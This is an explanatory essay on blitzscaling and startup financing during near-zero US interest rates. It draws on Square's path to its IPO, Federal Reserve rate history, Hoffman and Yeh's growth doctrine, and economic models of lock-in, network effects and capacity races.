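# Blitzscaling and venture capital in the years of near-zero interest rates

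## Terms, dates and the claim to be tested

Blitzscaling is the practice of growing a company as fast as possible, putting speed ahead of efficiency, before it is clear that the business will work. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, named it in 2015. By then short-term interest rates in the United States had been near zero for almost seven years, and investors were putting large sums into young technology companies that lost money. Many people in the industry later said that cheap money had let companies grow at a loss, and that this had spread new products quickly. This account is plausible, but it combines several claims about savers, funds, companies and customers, and some of them could be true while others are false.

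### One company, from founding to listing

Square, a payments company in San Francisco, is a convenient example because it was founded and went public during the first period of near-zero rates. Jack Dorsey and Jim McKelvey founded it in 2009 to let small sellers take card payments. A company like this has costs before it has customers and owns little that a bank would accept as security for a loan, so the founders raise money by selling shares instead.

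The usual buyer is a venture fund, which pools money from outside investors to buy shares in young private companies. Most funds run for about ten years. The investors, called limited partners, are mainly pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions. They leave the choice of companies to the fund's managers and can lose no more than they put in. They generally cannot get their money back until the managers have sold the shares.

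A startup raises money in rounds, labelled Series A, Series B and so on. In each round the company and the new investors agree on a price per share. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. Fortune (2015) reported that Square raised $180 million at $15.46 a share in its last private round, the Series E, in stages between September 2014 and October 2015. The valuation was $6 billion, according to a summary of the listing by the venture firm a16z (2015). Investors who bought about 3 percent of the company had therefore set a price for all of it. Square was a unicorn, the industry's term for a private company valued above $1 billion, and its Series E was a megadeal, a single private round of $100 million or more.

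Square was also losing money. By Fortune's figures, it lost $79 million on about $372 million of net revenue in the first half of 2014. In the first half of 2015 it lost $77.6 million on $560.5 million, so revenue had grown by half while the loss had barely changed. It lost another $53.9 million in the third quarter of 2015, when its loss was growing faster than a year before and its revenue more slowly. Money from investors lets a company keep operating at a loss like this.

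Investors in a startup eventually want cash, and there are two main ways to get it. Another company can buy the startup, or the startup can list on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), in which it sells shares to the public for the first time. Square took the second route, which required it to first file its accounts and plans with the US securities regulator. Square's *Prospectus* (2015), dated 14 October, still had blanks where the number of shares would go. On 18 November Square (2015) announced a price of $9.00 a share for 27 million shares. The company was selling 25.65 million of them, which would bring in about $231 million before fees, and a charitable fund that Dorsey had created was selling the rest. Trading was to begin on the New York Stock Exchange the next day.

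At $9.00 a share, Square was worth $3.2 billion, a little over half of its last private valuation. The shares closed their first day at $13.07, up 45 percent but still 15 percent below what the Series E investors had paid. Square had partly protected those investors by promising them extra shares if it listed below a set price.

Terms of that kind make private valuations hard to interpret. The finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev (2020) studied 135 US unicorns in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*. A company's valuation is usually calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest ones. But most unicorns gave their recent investors major protections that holders of older shares lacked, so the older shares are worth less. When Gornall and Strebulaev valued each class of share separately, they found that reported valuations averaged 48 percent above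 fair value, and that 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100 percent. At the average overstatement, a company with a reported valuation of $1 billion has a fair value of about $680 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold for a unicorn. The number of unicorns is thus a poor measure of how much value the venture industry created in a given year, though it may still be a fair sign of how eager investors were.

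### The policy rate and what "zero" meant

A policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend their reserve balances to one another overnight. A committee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets a target for this rate. Startups don't borrow at it, so it can affect them only indirectly, through what safe bonds pay and how much investors want in return for waiting.

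The longer investors must wait for profits, the more interest rates affect what those profits are worth today. An investor who could earn nothing elsewhere would pay up to $100 today for a certain $100 in ten years. If a safe alternative pays 5 percent a year, the same promise is worth about $61. Venture investors face heavy risk and so demand far more than the safe rate, but a rise in the safe rate still lowers the present value of distant profits. This calculation depends on the rate over the whole ten years, which the overnight rate does not fix. The Federal Reserve also tried to lower longer-term rates by buying large amounts of longer-term securities from the end of 2008 to October 2014.

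The interest rates described as "zero" in this period were slightly above it. On 16 December 2008 the Federal Reserve replaced its single target for the federal funds rate with a range of 0 to 0.25 percent. FRED's series for the single target, *Federal Funds Target Rate (DISCONTINUED)*, ends at that date and is replaced by separate series for the upper and lower limits.

These are also nominal rates, the rates written into contracts. A real rate is what remains after subtracting inflation. With inflation at the Federal Reserve's goal of 2 percent, a nominal rate of 0.25 percent is a real rate of about minus 1.75 percent, and a lender at that rate loses buying power every year. Nominal rates can therefore mislead. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its range to 3.75 to 4 percent. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, estimated that consumer prices had risen around 3.6 percent in the year to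 August, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) give 3.8 percent by the statistical method then in use and 3.6 percent by the one about to replace it. By either measure, a nominal rate near 4 percent was a real rate close to zero.

That calculation uses past inflation, but a lender cares about future inflation. The committee's median inflation forecast for 2027 was 2.3 percent, which would make the real rate roughly 1.5 percent. So one can call the policy rate of late 2026 high, moderate or nearly zero, depending on what one subtracts from it. Warsh said in the same statement that he would be "hard-pressed to describe broad financial conditions as restrictive".

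The dates below come mostly from the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations*, which lists changes to the target for the federal funds rate. For comparison, the target reached 5.25 percent in June 2006 and was still 4.25 percent at the end of 2007.

| Date | Target range (percent) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2008 | 0–0.25 | First near-zero period begins |
| 17 December 2015 | 0.25–0.50 | First rise |
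| 20 December 2018 | 2.25–2.50 | Top of the rises |
| 31 October 2019 | 1.50–1.75 | Third cut in three months |
| 16 March 2020 | 0–0.25 | Second near-zero period begins |
| 17 March 2022 | 0.25–0.50 | First rise |
| 27 July 2023 | 5.25–5.50 | Peak |
| 11 December 2025 | 3.50–3.75 | End of cuts that began in September 2024 |
| 16 September 2026 | 3.75–4.00 | First rise since 2023 |
| 28 October 2026 | 3.75–4.00 | No change |

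Economists call holding rates at this floor a zero-interest-rate policy, or ZIRP. In the strict sense, the United States had such a policy twice, for seven years from December 2008 and for two years from March 2020. Square's shares began trading four weeks before the first period ended.

People in the technology industry use "ZIRP" more loosely. Axios' *The hard questions raised by the ZIRP era* dates the era from roughly 2008 to 2021, and others start it in 2009. Both versions include more than four years, from December 2015 to March 2020, when the policy rate was above zero, and the Federal Reserve was raising it for three of those years. By these dates, a startup that sold shares in December 2018 did so in the ZIRP era, even though the rate had risen nine times in a row to more than 2 percent. The loose dates also end too early, since the rate stayed at its floor until March 2022. Comparisons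 of venture funding inside and outside the era will give different answers depending on which dates they use.

### The claim

Stated in full, the claim that cheap money and blitzscaling sped up the spread of new technology has four links:

1. Low interest rates pushed money into venture funds.
2. The funds wanted the companies they owned to grow fast.
3. The startups spent the money on growth.
4. Products therefore reached the public sooner than they otherwise would have.

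The claim holds only if all four parts are true. If low rates did not help venture funds, they do not explain what the startups achieved. If startups spent the money on things that brought in no users, more funding would have changed little for the public.

Pension funds must pay pensions whatever bonds yield, so when safe bonds yield almost nothing, their managers may look for higher returns in riskier investments such as venture funds. Axios gave the industry's view that business models built on years of losses and a large profit at the end seemed sensible when rates were near zero and failed when rates rose above 5 percent. It also described a rival account, in which the Federal Reserve was responding to economic conditions. On this account, governments and companies did not want to borrow much, investors around the world had capital to place, and interest rates would have been low under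 almost any policy. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, leaned towards this view, telling Axios that the fundamentals of the economy had changed and that "monetary policy is just a part of that story". If he is right, the glut of capital may have both lowered interest rates and filled venture funds, and the two would have moved together even if neither caused the other. A correlation between them is therefore not enough to show which account is right.

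Whether cheap money made funds want speed is a separate question. A fund with a life of about ten years has a reason to hurry at any interest rate. Hoffman's doctrine may have changed what investors and founders thought was wise, or described what they were already doing.

A company's loss can have many causes. Square lost $131.5 million in the first nine months of 2015, but the total alone does not show how much of the loss came from winning new customers and how much from running the business.

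The last link is the hardest to test because it concerns something that did not happen. According to a16z, sellers took 638 million card payments through Square in the year to September 2015, worth $32.4 billion and made with about 180 million cards, when the company was only six years old. To tell whether investors' money brought such wide use forward, we would have to know how fast Square would have grown with less money, and what banks and rival startups would have offered the same sellers in the meantime. This question is also narrower than whether blitzscaling was a good idea, since a company can spread a product widely and then go bankrupt, and investors can profit from a product that would have spread just as fast without them.

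Two further questions concern the chain as a whole. One is whether the pattern is older than 2008. Startups in the 1990s called spending heavily on market share ahead of profit "get big fast", a decade before the policy rate came near zero. If investors and founders behaved in much the same way then, the pattern did not require near-zero rates, although such rates may still have made it larger or more common.

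The other question is whether the pattern depends on AI. The boom in AI investment picked up after the Federal Reserve had raised rates, and from the start of 2023 to October 2026 the policy rate never fell below 3.5 percent. Capital spending in the United States nonetheless reached a historically high share of national output, led by high-technology investment, as Warsh said on 28 October in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Perhaps AI attracts money at any interest rate, because investors expect so much of it or because it needs so many expensive computers before it earns anything. AI investment may even be raising interest rates. The minutes of the September meeting cite market commentary that heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure was competing for capital and helping to push up yields on US government bonds.

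## The principles Hoffman and Yeh taught

Hoffman developed the doctrine of blitzscaling over about three years, in a university course, a magazine interview and a book. The course, CS183C, ran at Stanford in the autumn of 2015, in the last months of the first near-zero period. Hoffman taught it with John Lilly, another partner at the venture firm Greylock, Allen Blue, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh, an entrepreneur and writer. Rao (2015) reported in *Venture capitalist Reid Hoffman to teach Stanford class on ‘blitzscaling’* that the students would come mainly from computer science. The guests would include Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, which trains and invests in new startups. Altman had already taught a Stanford class on founding a company, and Hoffman intended his course as the sequel, about what to do once the company exists.

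The ideas were older than the course. Hackford (2019), in *Blitzscaling*, traces them to Hoffman's experience of the dot-com boom and bust, and of the online payments company PayPal, which grew exponentially before it had a business model. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, in *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley’s favorite growth strategy*, retells the PayPal story from Hoffman and Yeh's book. In 2000, eight years before the policy rate first reached its floor, PayPal was growing by 5 percent a day, fast enough to double in size in about two weeks. Users could pay by credit card for free, and PayPal paid the card companies' 3 percent charge on each payment, so its losses grew as more people used it. It later charged businesses for accepting payments and persuaded most customers to pay from their bank accounts, which cost it much less. eBay then bought it for $1.5 billion.

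### How the definition changed

In *CS183C*, his September 2015 announcement of the class, Hoffman described blitzscaling as how to scale at speed. In an April 2016 interview with Harvard Business Review, he said the goal was to become the "first mover at scale". By August 2018, when he published *Theranos*, an essay on the failed blood-testing company, the definition had reached its present form, putting speed ahead of efficiency under uncertainty. The book followed in October.

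Under the early wording, any company that got big quickly had blitzscaled. The later definition describes a decision, so a company can blitzscale and fail, or grow quickly without blitzscaling. Hoffman also dropped the emphasis on being the first mover. In Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* (2019), he put it as "Not first mover, but first to scale." A company can enter a market late and still be the first to become large in it.

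### Four kinds of growth

In *The Blitzscaling Basics*, adapted from their book, Hoffman and Yeh (2019) sort growth by what a company puts first and by how sure it is that its spending will pay off.

| | Uncertain | Certain |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency first** | Classic startup growth | Classic scaleup growth |
| **Speed first** | Blitzscaling | Fastscaling |

In classic startup growth, a company spends as little as it can while it looks for product-market fit, meaning evidence that a definable group of customers strongly wants its product. In classic scaleup growth, a company already knows its market and approves only projects whose expected return exceeds the cost of capital.

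Fastscaling means overspending at a known cost. Suppose a company knows it can win a customer for $100 and that each customer will bring in $150 over the years. It might pay $130 per customer to grow faster, and a bank could work out whether to lend it the money. A blitzscaler spends before it knows either number, so it needs investors who will accept a gamble. Hoffman and Yeh say it usually needs more money than a fastscaler, because it must keep enough in reserve to recover from its mistakes.

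Hoffman and Yeh say a company usually goes through classic startup growth until it has product-market fit, blitzscaling until it dominates its market, fastscaling as the business matures, and classic scaleup growth once it is an established leader. Its size over time follows an S-shaped curve. Their own examples follow this order less neatly. Facebook's revenue grew by 2,150 percent, 433 percent and 219 percent in its first few years and reached $153 million in 2007. Growth then fell below 100 percent a year, but rose above it again before revenue passed $2 billion in 2010. They say Apple has been through the cycle several times with different products, and could skip the cautious first stage under Steve Jobs.

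Whether a company is blitzscaling or fastscaling depends on what its managers know, which is hard to see from outside. Square's losses in 2014 and 2015 would count as fastscaling if its managers knew what each new seller was worth to the company, and as blitzscaling if they were guessing. This makes the doctrine hard to test, since a list of fast-growing, loss-making companies will contain both kinds.

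Hoffman has also been inconsistent about how much uncertainty is acceptable. In Marinova's *Hey Reid Hoffman, What Is Blitzscaling?* (2018), he says that a company starts blitzscaling while still working on its business plan. Yet in Brancaccio and Mehta's *The LinkedIn co-founder on "Blitzscaling" a company while mitigating risk* (2018), he says the lesson of the dot-com years was to make sure there will eventually be a business. Once founders are sure of that, they should not focus on early revenue or unit economics, meaning what the company earns or loses on each customer. But PayPal had no business model when it was growing fastest. The two pieces of advice fit together only if founders can recognise a sound business before they know how it will make money.

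### What the doctrine promises

A company that blitzscales faces the uncertainty of a startup, and if it fails, the failure is larger and more public. Hoffman and Yeh think the risk is still rational when the prize is big enough and the competition for it is intense enough. The prize is first-scaler advantage, a lasting lead for the first company to reach large scale.

In *Blitzscaling*, Hoffman and Yeh (2018) promise dominance, and profit only eventually. They describe techniques for building "dominant, world-leading businesses in record time" and present Amazon's thin profits as the intended result of heavy investment. They argue that efficiency hardly matters if you win a market and doesn't matter at all if you lose. O'Reilly complains that the book's marketing offers "massively valuable" companies, rather than massively profitable or enduring ones. The complaint is fair about profit,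 but Hoffman does promise endurance. In Currier's *Reid Hoffman’s Playbook for Growth and Network Effects*, an interview about the book, Hoffman describes the aim as a "massively valuable and lasting franchise".

So a company's early losses are not evidence against blitzscaling. The strategy can only be judged later, by whether the company kept its lead and whether that lead was worth the money spent to gain it.

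In an extract from the book, Hoffman and Yeh also tell entrepreneurs that blitzscaling is the main way major new technologies establish themselves and replace their predecessors. That could accurately describe how successful companies behave even if the technologies would have spread just as fast without blitzscaling.

### Five sizes of company

Hoffman and Yeh divide a company's growth into five stages named after human communities. The entrepreneur David Cummings listed the ranges for these stages in *The Startup Stages in Blitzscaling* (December 2015).

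| Stage | Employees | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Under 10 | Under $10 million |
| Tribe | Tens | $10 million or more |
| Village | Hundreds | $100 million or more |
| City | Thousands | $1 billion or more |
| Nation | Tens of thousands | $5 billion or more |

The boundaries between stages are rough. In September, Rao had described the "village" of the planned course as a company with fewer than 50 people. A company can also be at one stage by staff and another by revenue. By the book's figures, the Chinese internet company Tencent had more than ten thousand employees in 2010, which made it a nation, but its revenue of nearly $2 billion made it a city.

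A company's work changes at each stage. A family has no specialists, but by the village stage the company is hiring its first lawyers and setting up a proper accounting department. According to a summary of the book by the company Intent HQ, the founder personally does whatever makes the company grow at the family stage, manages the people who do it at the tribe stage, designs an organisation to do it at the village stage, and decides on goals and strategy by the city stage. Managers who were good at one stage may be poor at the next, and Hoffman told Marinova that founders will probably replace about half of their management team along the way.

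Money alone doesn't get a company from one stage to the next. Hoffman and Yeh cite the software company Oracle, which focused so heavily on sales in the late 1980s and early 1990s that its technology and finances fell behind, and it nearly went bankrupt.

### Which businesses can grow this way

Founders are supposed to have a business that can benefit from growing fast before they spend money on speed. Hoffman told Currier that they should maximise four growth factors and minimise two growth limiters.

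Market size, the first growth factor, limits how large a company can become. Distribution is how the company reaches customers, ideally at little cost. On mobile phones, where people rarely discover products by browsing an app store, successful companies have relied on existing networks and on virality, in which users bring in other users. The book's example of virality is Slack, a workplace messaging company whose users added many colleagues at a time. Slack raised $17 million in its first five years, then another $163 million within eight months of launching its product.

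Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product. If it is high, a company that loses money while growing can make money once it is large. PayPal's card payments had a low gross margin in 2000, so the company had to change both what it charged and how people paid.

The remaining growth factor is the network effect, by which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. LinkedIn had several kinds. Each new member made the network a little more useful to the others. More members also attracted more employers, which made the site more useful to people open to a new job. And as a LinkedIn profile became a standard way to present oneself, it took over much of the role of the résumé. Such a network is of little use until many people have joined, which is one reason Hoffman gives for growing quickly at the start.

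The growth limiters are a lack of product-market fit and a lack of operational scalability, which is the ability to serve many more customers without overwhelming the company's staff or systems. Investors' money can pay for more staff and computers, but it can't make people want the product.

Hoffman also told Currier that a good product that reaches customers easily will nearly always beat a great one that is poorly distributed. If so, the first product to reach the public may not be the best available. Fast growth could then spread a technology while also settling, perhaps too early, which version people use.

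### The counterintuitive rules

Hoffman and Yeh (2018) write in *When to throw out the rules* that a blitzscaling company may have to drop habits such as careful planning, cautious investment and courteous service. Most of the book's nine "counterintuitive rules" advise founders to accept some kind of poor quality for a while.

One principle is to launch a product that embarrasses you. LinkedIn opened with little more than a profile page, a way to invite people and limited messaging. Hoffman argues that a company learns what to fix from real users, so getting them sooner lets it learn sooner. He applies the rule mostly to consumer internet products, and agreed with Brancaccio that makers of medical devices should not follow it.

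Another rule, to ignore your customers, seems to contradict this. It comes from PayPal, where emailed complaints were growing exponentially. Hoffman told Marinova that the company left many of them unanswered because people needed the service and would put up with being ignored for a time. This let staff work on the product instead of answering email. Hoffman added that ignoring customers forever would kill the company. The two rules fit together if founders study how people use the product but don't try to satisfy each early user, on the reasoning that future customers will far outnumber present ones.

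The book applies the same logic to hiring. It advises founders to look for "Ms. Right Now", someone who can do the job at the company's present size, rather than wait for the ideal candidate. The job will change within a year or two, so even the ideal candidate would not remain a perfect match.

Hoffman and Yeh also taught founders to do things that don't scale, such as work by hand that would be impossible with a million customers. According to Intent HQ's summary, a company uses these makeshift methods until it reaches the next size, replaces them with ones that can handle more customers, then starts on new makeshift methods, and repeats this until it reaches "complete market dominance". The summary also lists warning signs, including slowing growth relative to the market, falling productivity per employee and worsening unit economics. A founder who took too literally the advice not to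 focus on unit economics would miss the last sign.

### When to do it, and the price of capital

Hoffman recommends blitzscaling only to some companies. In the 2019 talk published by Greylock, he gave three conditions: existing or expected competition, early access to what he calls "blitzcapital", and enough product-market fit that, in his metaphor, more money will make the company take off rather than hit the mountain.

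The book opens with a story about competition. In 2011 Airbnb, through which people rent out their homes to travellers, had raised $7 million and had 40 employees in a single office. That March, the German investors Oliver, Marc and Alexander Samwer launched Wimdu, which closely resembled Airbnb. Within weeks Wimdu had $90 million, 400 employees and 20 offices across Europe, and the Samwers offered to sell it to Airbnb for a quarter of Airbnb's shares. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, asked several people for advice, including Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Airbnb. Chesky refused the offer, raised $112 million and bought a smaller German copy of Airbnb. By the spring of 2012 Airbnb had nine offices abroad, and bookings had risen tenfold since February 2011.

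Chesky later told the Stanford class that the Samwers "forced us to scale faster than we ever would have". This is some evidence that a rival can push a company to expand sooner, though Chesky was recalling a contest he had won. The story also shows the limits of speed and money, since Wimdu had more of both at first and still lost. Hoffman and Yeh report that Hoffman's advice at the time was that Airbnb could win because it was already benefiting from network effects.

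Competition is also a fairly loose condition, and it excludes fewer companies than the need for access to capital does. Hoffman told Marinova that in a connected world competition "can come from anywhere", so almost any founder can claim to expect some.

Hoffman had used the word "blitzcapital" in the title of an essay in May 2017, calling it "sometimes crazy, sometimes essential to great technology businesses". The term means enough money to pay for deliberately inefficient growth. In the Greylock talk, Hoffman said that blitzscaling broadly takes as much capital as a company can get, and that startups in Silicon Valley and China have an advantage because they can raise it early. He warned founders against trying to maximize their percentage of the company instead of the value of their shares. But he added that if capital is extremely expensive, the company is probably not yet ready to blitzscale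 well.

For a startup, expensive capital means giving up a larger part of the company for a given sum. Suppose investors expect a company to be worth $1 billion in ten years. If they want a return of 20 percent a year, they will value it at about $162 million today, and an investment of $30 million will buy them about 19 percent of it. If they want 25 percent a year, the value falls to about $107 million and the same investment buys about 28 percent. These figures ignore the shares the company will sell in later rounds. A rise in safe interest rates could push up the return investors want and make some companies wait.

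Hoffman's remark could tie the doctrine to financing conditions, but it could also refer to a single company's circumstances. Capital may be expensive for one company because investors doubt its product, even while its peers raise money easily. A founder who receives a low offer can't easily tell whether the cause is the market or the company. Hoffman made the remark in June 2019, when the policy rate was 2.25 to 2.50 percent, and evidently did not think that rate ruled out blitzscaling.

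Hoffman also treats fundraising as a test of whether blitzscaling is working. He told Marinova that if someone will write a cheque for $50 million, $100 million or $200 million after a genuine conversation about the business, the company is at least on track. But the size of the cheque also depends on how much money investors have to place. When funds have plenty of money, more companies will pass the test, including some that would have failed it a few years earlier, so founders would get the least warning when capital is cheapest. Hoffman recommends other checks, such as the rate at which customers leave, and in Hackford's account he warns against "fake" growth produced by injections of capital. He also conceded to Marinova that founders can't fully know whether blitzscaling is working until they are close to the destination.

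### Responsible blitzscaling

Anyone who accepts poor quality on purpose needs a way to decide which failures are tolerable. In the book's chapter *Responsible Blitzscaling*, Hoffman and Yeh classify risks as known or unknown and as systemic or nonsystemic. A nonsystemic risk is localised and affects at most part of a system, while a systemic risk can damage or destroy all of it, directly or through a chain of further failures.

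They give four possible responses:

- **Act decisively at once.** In 2011 a guest wrecked an Airbnb host's home in San Francisco. After a weak first response, Chesky apologised publicly and guaranteed hosts up to $50,000 for property damage.
- **Patch the problem now and fix it later.** PayPal could not yet prevent credit card fraud, so it covered users' losses while it built better detection.
- **Note the problem and commit to dealing with it later.** PayPal put off work on illegal transactions because it had few transactions of any kind and thought crime unlikely.
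- **Let it burn.** An unknown, nonsystemic risk may not be worth the time it takes to analyse.

The meaning of "systemic risk" varies across these sources. The chapter's examples include nuclear war and an engineered pandemic, but also Airbnb hosts losing trust in Airbnb. In *Thinking about risk*, part of their video course, Hoffman and Yeh reserve immediate action for threats to the company's existence. In the Greylock talk, Hoffman counts serious harm to an individual as systemic, along with breaking a payment or logistics system that society depends on. A defect that seriously hurts a few customers would be systemic by the Greylock definition, but it may not threaten the company, so a founder following the video course could decide to leave it for later.

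Founders also have to judge which risks are systemic before they know how large the company will become, and growth can turn a tolerable risk into a systemic one. Hoffman and Yeh admit that the distinction is "dynamic, not static". If Facebook had remained a network for students at a few universities, they write, its problems with privacy and false news would have been largely local. Once it had data on more than 200 million Americans, the same problems could affect society as a whole.

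Hoffman and Yeh advise companies to look ahead at each stage. In the family and tribe stages, founders should imagine that the company has become a global giant and ask whom it would harm, because a small company can still change its business model or abandon the idea. By the village stage, the company has data to extrapolate from and should ask which problems will be "functionally impossible to fix at scale" if left alone. Hoffman and Yeh deliberately say "impossible" rather than "difficult", because a company that stops to fix everything difficult may lose to a rival. In GIC's *Reid Hoffman on Blitzscaling* (2019), an interview by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Hoffman also suggests a "red team" inside the company to identify and manage risks early.

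This would catch some problems, especially those that similar companies have already had, but it does less for unknown risks. A founder who leaves an unknown risk alone because it is nonsystemic has already judged how far it could spread, without the analysis to support that judgment. Hoffman and Yeh seem unsure how to classify social media. They include the fear that it is uniquely harmful among worries that are "actually nonsystemic risks", and compare it to old alarms about printing and newspapers. Later in the chapter, they write that if Facebook's failures swayed the 2016 presidential election, that was undoubtedly a systemic jolt. They had more than a decade of evidence about Facebook, which its founders did not have when they started.

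Hoffman's strictest rule appears in the *Theranos* essay, which says that for mortal or systemic risks, a company needs answers "often before you deploy, and always before you scale". Two months later, he was more lenient about Facebook, which had scaled long before. When Brancaccio asked about Facebook's effect on democracy, Hoffman said that companies should put more into reducing risks as they grow, and that Facebook now had hundreds of engineers working on the accuracy of content and on interference by foreign states.

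## When reaching scale first pays

Blitzscaling pays only if the advantage of reaching scale first lasts and is worth more than it costs to win. In many trades a lead does not last. A restaurant that doubles its customers needs more cooks and tables, and a rival can open across the street. A lead tends to sustain itself only where size makes a company's product better or cheaper, which economists call increasing returns. Sources of increasing returns include network effects and learning by doing, in which a company's costs fall as it gains production experience.

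### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that under increasing returns, chance events can commit a whole market to one technology, and not necessarily the better one. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers use both sides at first, but once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. A small reward for switching would then not persuade anyone to change sides.

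In Arthur's model, two technologies compete for a stream of buyers who each choose once. Half of the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose a buyer gets $10 of value from the preferred technology and $8 from the other, plus 10 cents for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. While the two are nearly level, buyers choose the one they prefer. But once A leads by more than 20 buyers, even those who prefer B do better with A, and every later buyer chooses it. Arthur proved that one technology always gets this far ahead eventually. Under diminishing returns, where each technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, the two share the market.

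Nobody in the model owns the technologies or sets their prices. If A had an owner, that owner would have a reason to spend early, because the same money wins many more buyers before lock-in than after it. While A and B have the same number of buyers, a discount of just over $2 on A will win a buyer who prefers B, and the discount needed shrinks as A pulls ahead. If B is already 100 buyers ahead, even people who prefer A need a discount of more than $8, and those who prefer B need more than $12.

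Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the problems that economists attribute to network effects. By that reasoning, an investor who backs the better technology early could keep the public from getting stuck with the worse one. But the owner of the worse technology can also offer discounts, and may have more money.

### What a larger network is worth

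Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, give a simple formula for what a user gains by joining a network:

**net benefit = r + v(n) − p**

Here *r* is what the product alone is worth to that user, *n* is the number of users they expect the network to have, *v(n)* is the extra value those users bring, and *p* is the price. The extra value rises with *n*, but each new user adds less than the one before.

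Suppose *v(n)* is √*n*/100 dollars. A network of 1 million users then adds $10 of value for each user, and a network of 4 million adds $20. Someone who values the product itself at $5 would pay up to $15 to join the smaller network and $25 to join the larger one. The larger company can charge almost $10 more and still win this customer. But its next million users will add only about $2.36 of value for each user, while its first million added $10.

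Customers have to choose before they know how large each network will become. If they expect one company to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. A large funding round could therefore help a startup before it spends any of the money, by persuading customers that its network will be the largest. But in the model, it is always possible for all the companies to share the market equally. A single winner is more likely when the product is worth little on its own and the network effect is strong.

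The size of a company's own network also matters less if its users can reach people on other networks. A telephone subscriber can call customers of other telephone companies, so the value of the service depends on the size of the combined network. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with others, even when compatibility would benefit society as a whole.

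### A race between two firms

Suppose a market is worth $10 billion to the company that wins it, and a firm has a 20 percent chance of winning. Spending another $1 billion would raise its chance to 40 percent. The extra 20 percentage points are worth $2 billion, so the spending pays. In general, spending pays when the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, is more than the cost. At these odds and this cost, the prize has to exceed $5 billion. If it is $4 billion, the expected gain is $0.8 billion and the spending does not pay, even if no rival responds.

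If a rival matches the spending and the odds return to 20 percent, each firm has lost $1 billion. Whether the rival should match depends on what happens if it doesn't. Suppose a firm that holds back while its rival spends sees its own chance fall to 5 percent. Its expected profit with a $10 billion prize is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
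| **Firm spends** | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

Each firm does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend and end up with $1 billion each. If both had held back, each would have had $2 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With a prize of $6 billion, a firm still gains by spending if its rival holds back. But once one firm has spent, the other expects $0.3 billion if it holds back and only $0.2 billion if it matches, so it should hold back. The first firm can then expect $1.4 billion, more than either would get from racing for the $10 billion prize. Spending first is worth most when the prize is large enough to justify spending by one firm but not by both. Anything that makes the prize look larger, including a lower discount rate on distant profits, can lead both firms to spend.

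These calculations treat the odds as known, but a blitzscaler may misjudge both the odds and the prize. If the extra $1 billion would really raise the chance of winning by only 8 points, it would be a bad investment even for a $10 billion prize.

A race that wastes investors' money can still help the public. If both firms spend their $1 billion on discounts or on opening in new cities, more people may get the product sooner. If they spend it outbidding each other for the same engineers and advertising space, much less of the money reaches users.

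### When capacity outruns demand

The two-firm example leaves out the time it takes to build a large company. In *Getting Big Too Fast*, Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007) simulated two identical manufacturers competing to sell a new product, using figures typical of consumer electronics such as camcorders. Increasing returns came from learning by doing, which cut a firm's unit costs by 30 percent each time its total production doubled. One firm aggressively cut prices and built enough capacity to serve at least 80 percent of the market. The other, more conservative, was content with half and would accept less to avoid excess capacity.

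The simulation covered 40 years. Demand spread partly by word of mouth, and sales peaked after about 20 years in the slow market and about six in the fast one. Sterman and colleagues first let both firms adjust their capacity instantly. They then made adjustments take a year on average, so the firms had to forecast demand. The firms did this by assuming that recent growth would continue. The table gives each firm's total profit in billions of dollars, discounted to the start of the simulation.

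| | Slow market, no delay | Slow market, delay | Fast market, no delay | Fast market, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two conservative firms | 3.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Aggressive firm facing a conservative one | 5.1 | 4.8 | 9.4 | −1.7 |
| Conservative firm facing an aggressive one | 2.1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Each of two aggressive firms | 3.2 | −7.0 | 6.5 | −19.7 |

Without the delay, aggression is always the better choice for each firm, and the result is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the simple race. With the delay, aggression pays only if the market is slow enough and the rival gives way. Sterman and colleagues also call the slow market with a delay a prisoner's dilemma, but aggression isn't always the better choice in their own figures. A firm facing an aggressive rival in that market earns $0.9 billion by giving way and loses $7 billion by fighting. Each firm wants to be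 the aggressive one, and the worst outcome comes when neither gives way.

In the fast market, the aggressive firm starts with too little capacity. Orders pile up for the first year and a half, and the firm keeps building. Demand is still growing by then, but at a slowing rate, and a forecast that extends recent growth misses the change. Orders peak just before the sixth year, when the firm has far more capacity than it needs. The firm soon uses less than half of that capacity, while its fixed costs stay high and the glut pushes prices down.

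The aggressive firm gains the cost advantage it sought, with unit costs 57 percent below its rival's by the end of the simulation. That gap is bigger than when capacity adjusted instantly. The firm still loses money, because its losses from excess capacity are larger than what the cost advantage earns. So a company can reach scale first, benefit from increasing returns and still have been better off growing more slowly.

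Sterman and colleagues compare this with JDS Uniphase, a maker of fibre-optic equipment that expanded rapidly in the late 1990s. When demand collapsed, the company cut more than 23,000 jobs, 81 percent of its workforce. It lost about $60 billion between 2001 and 2003.

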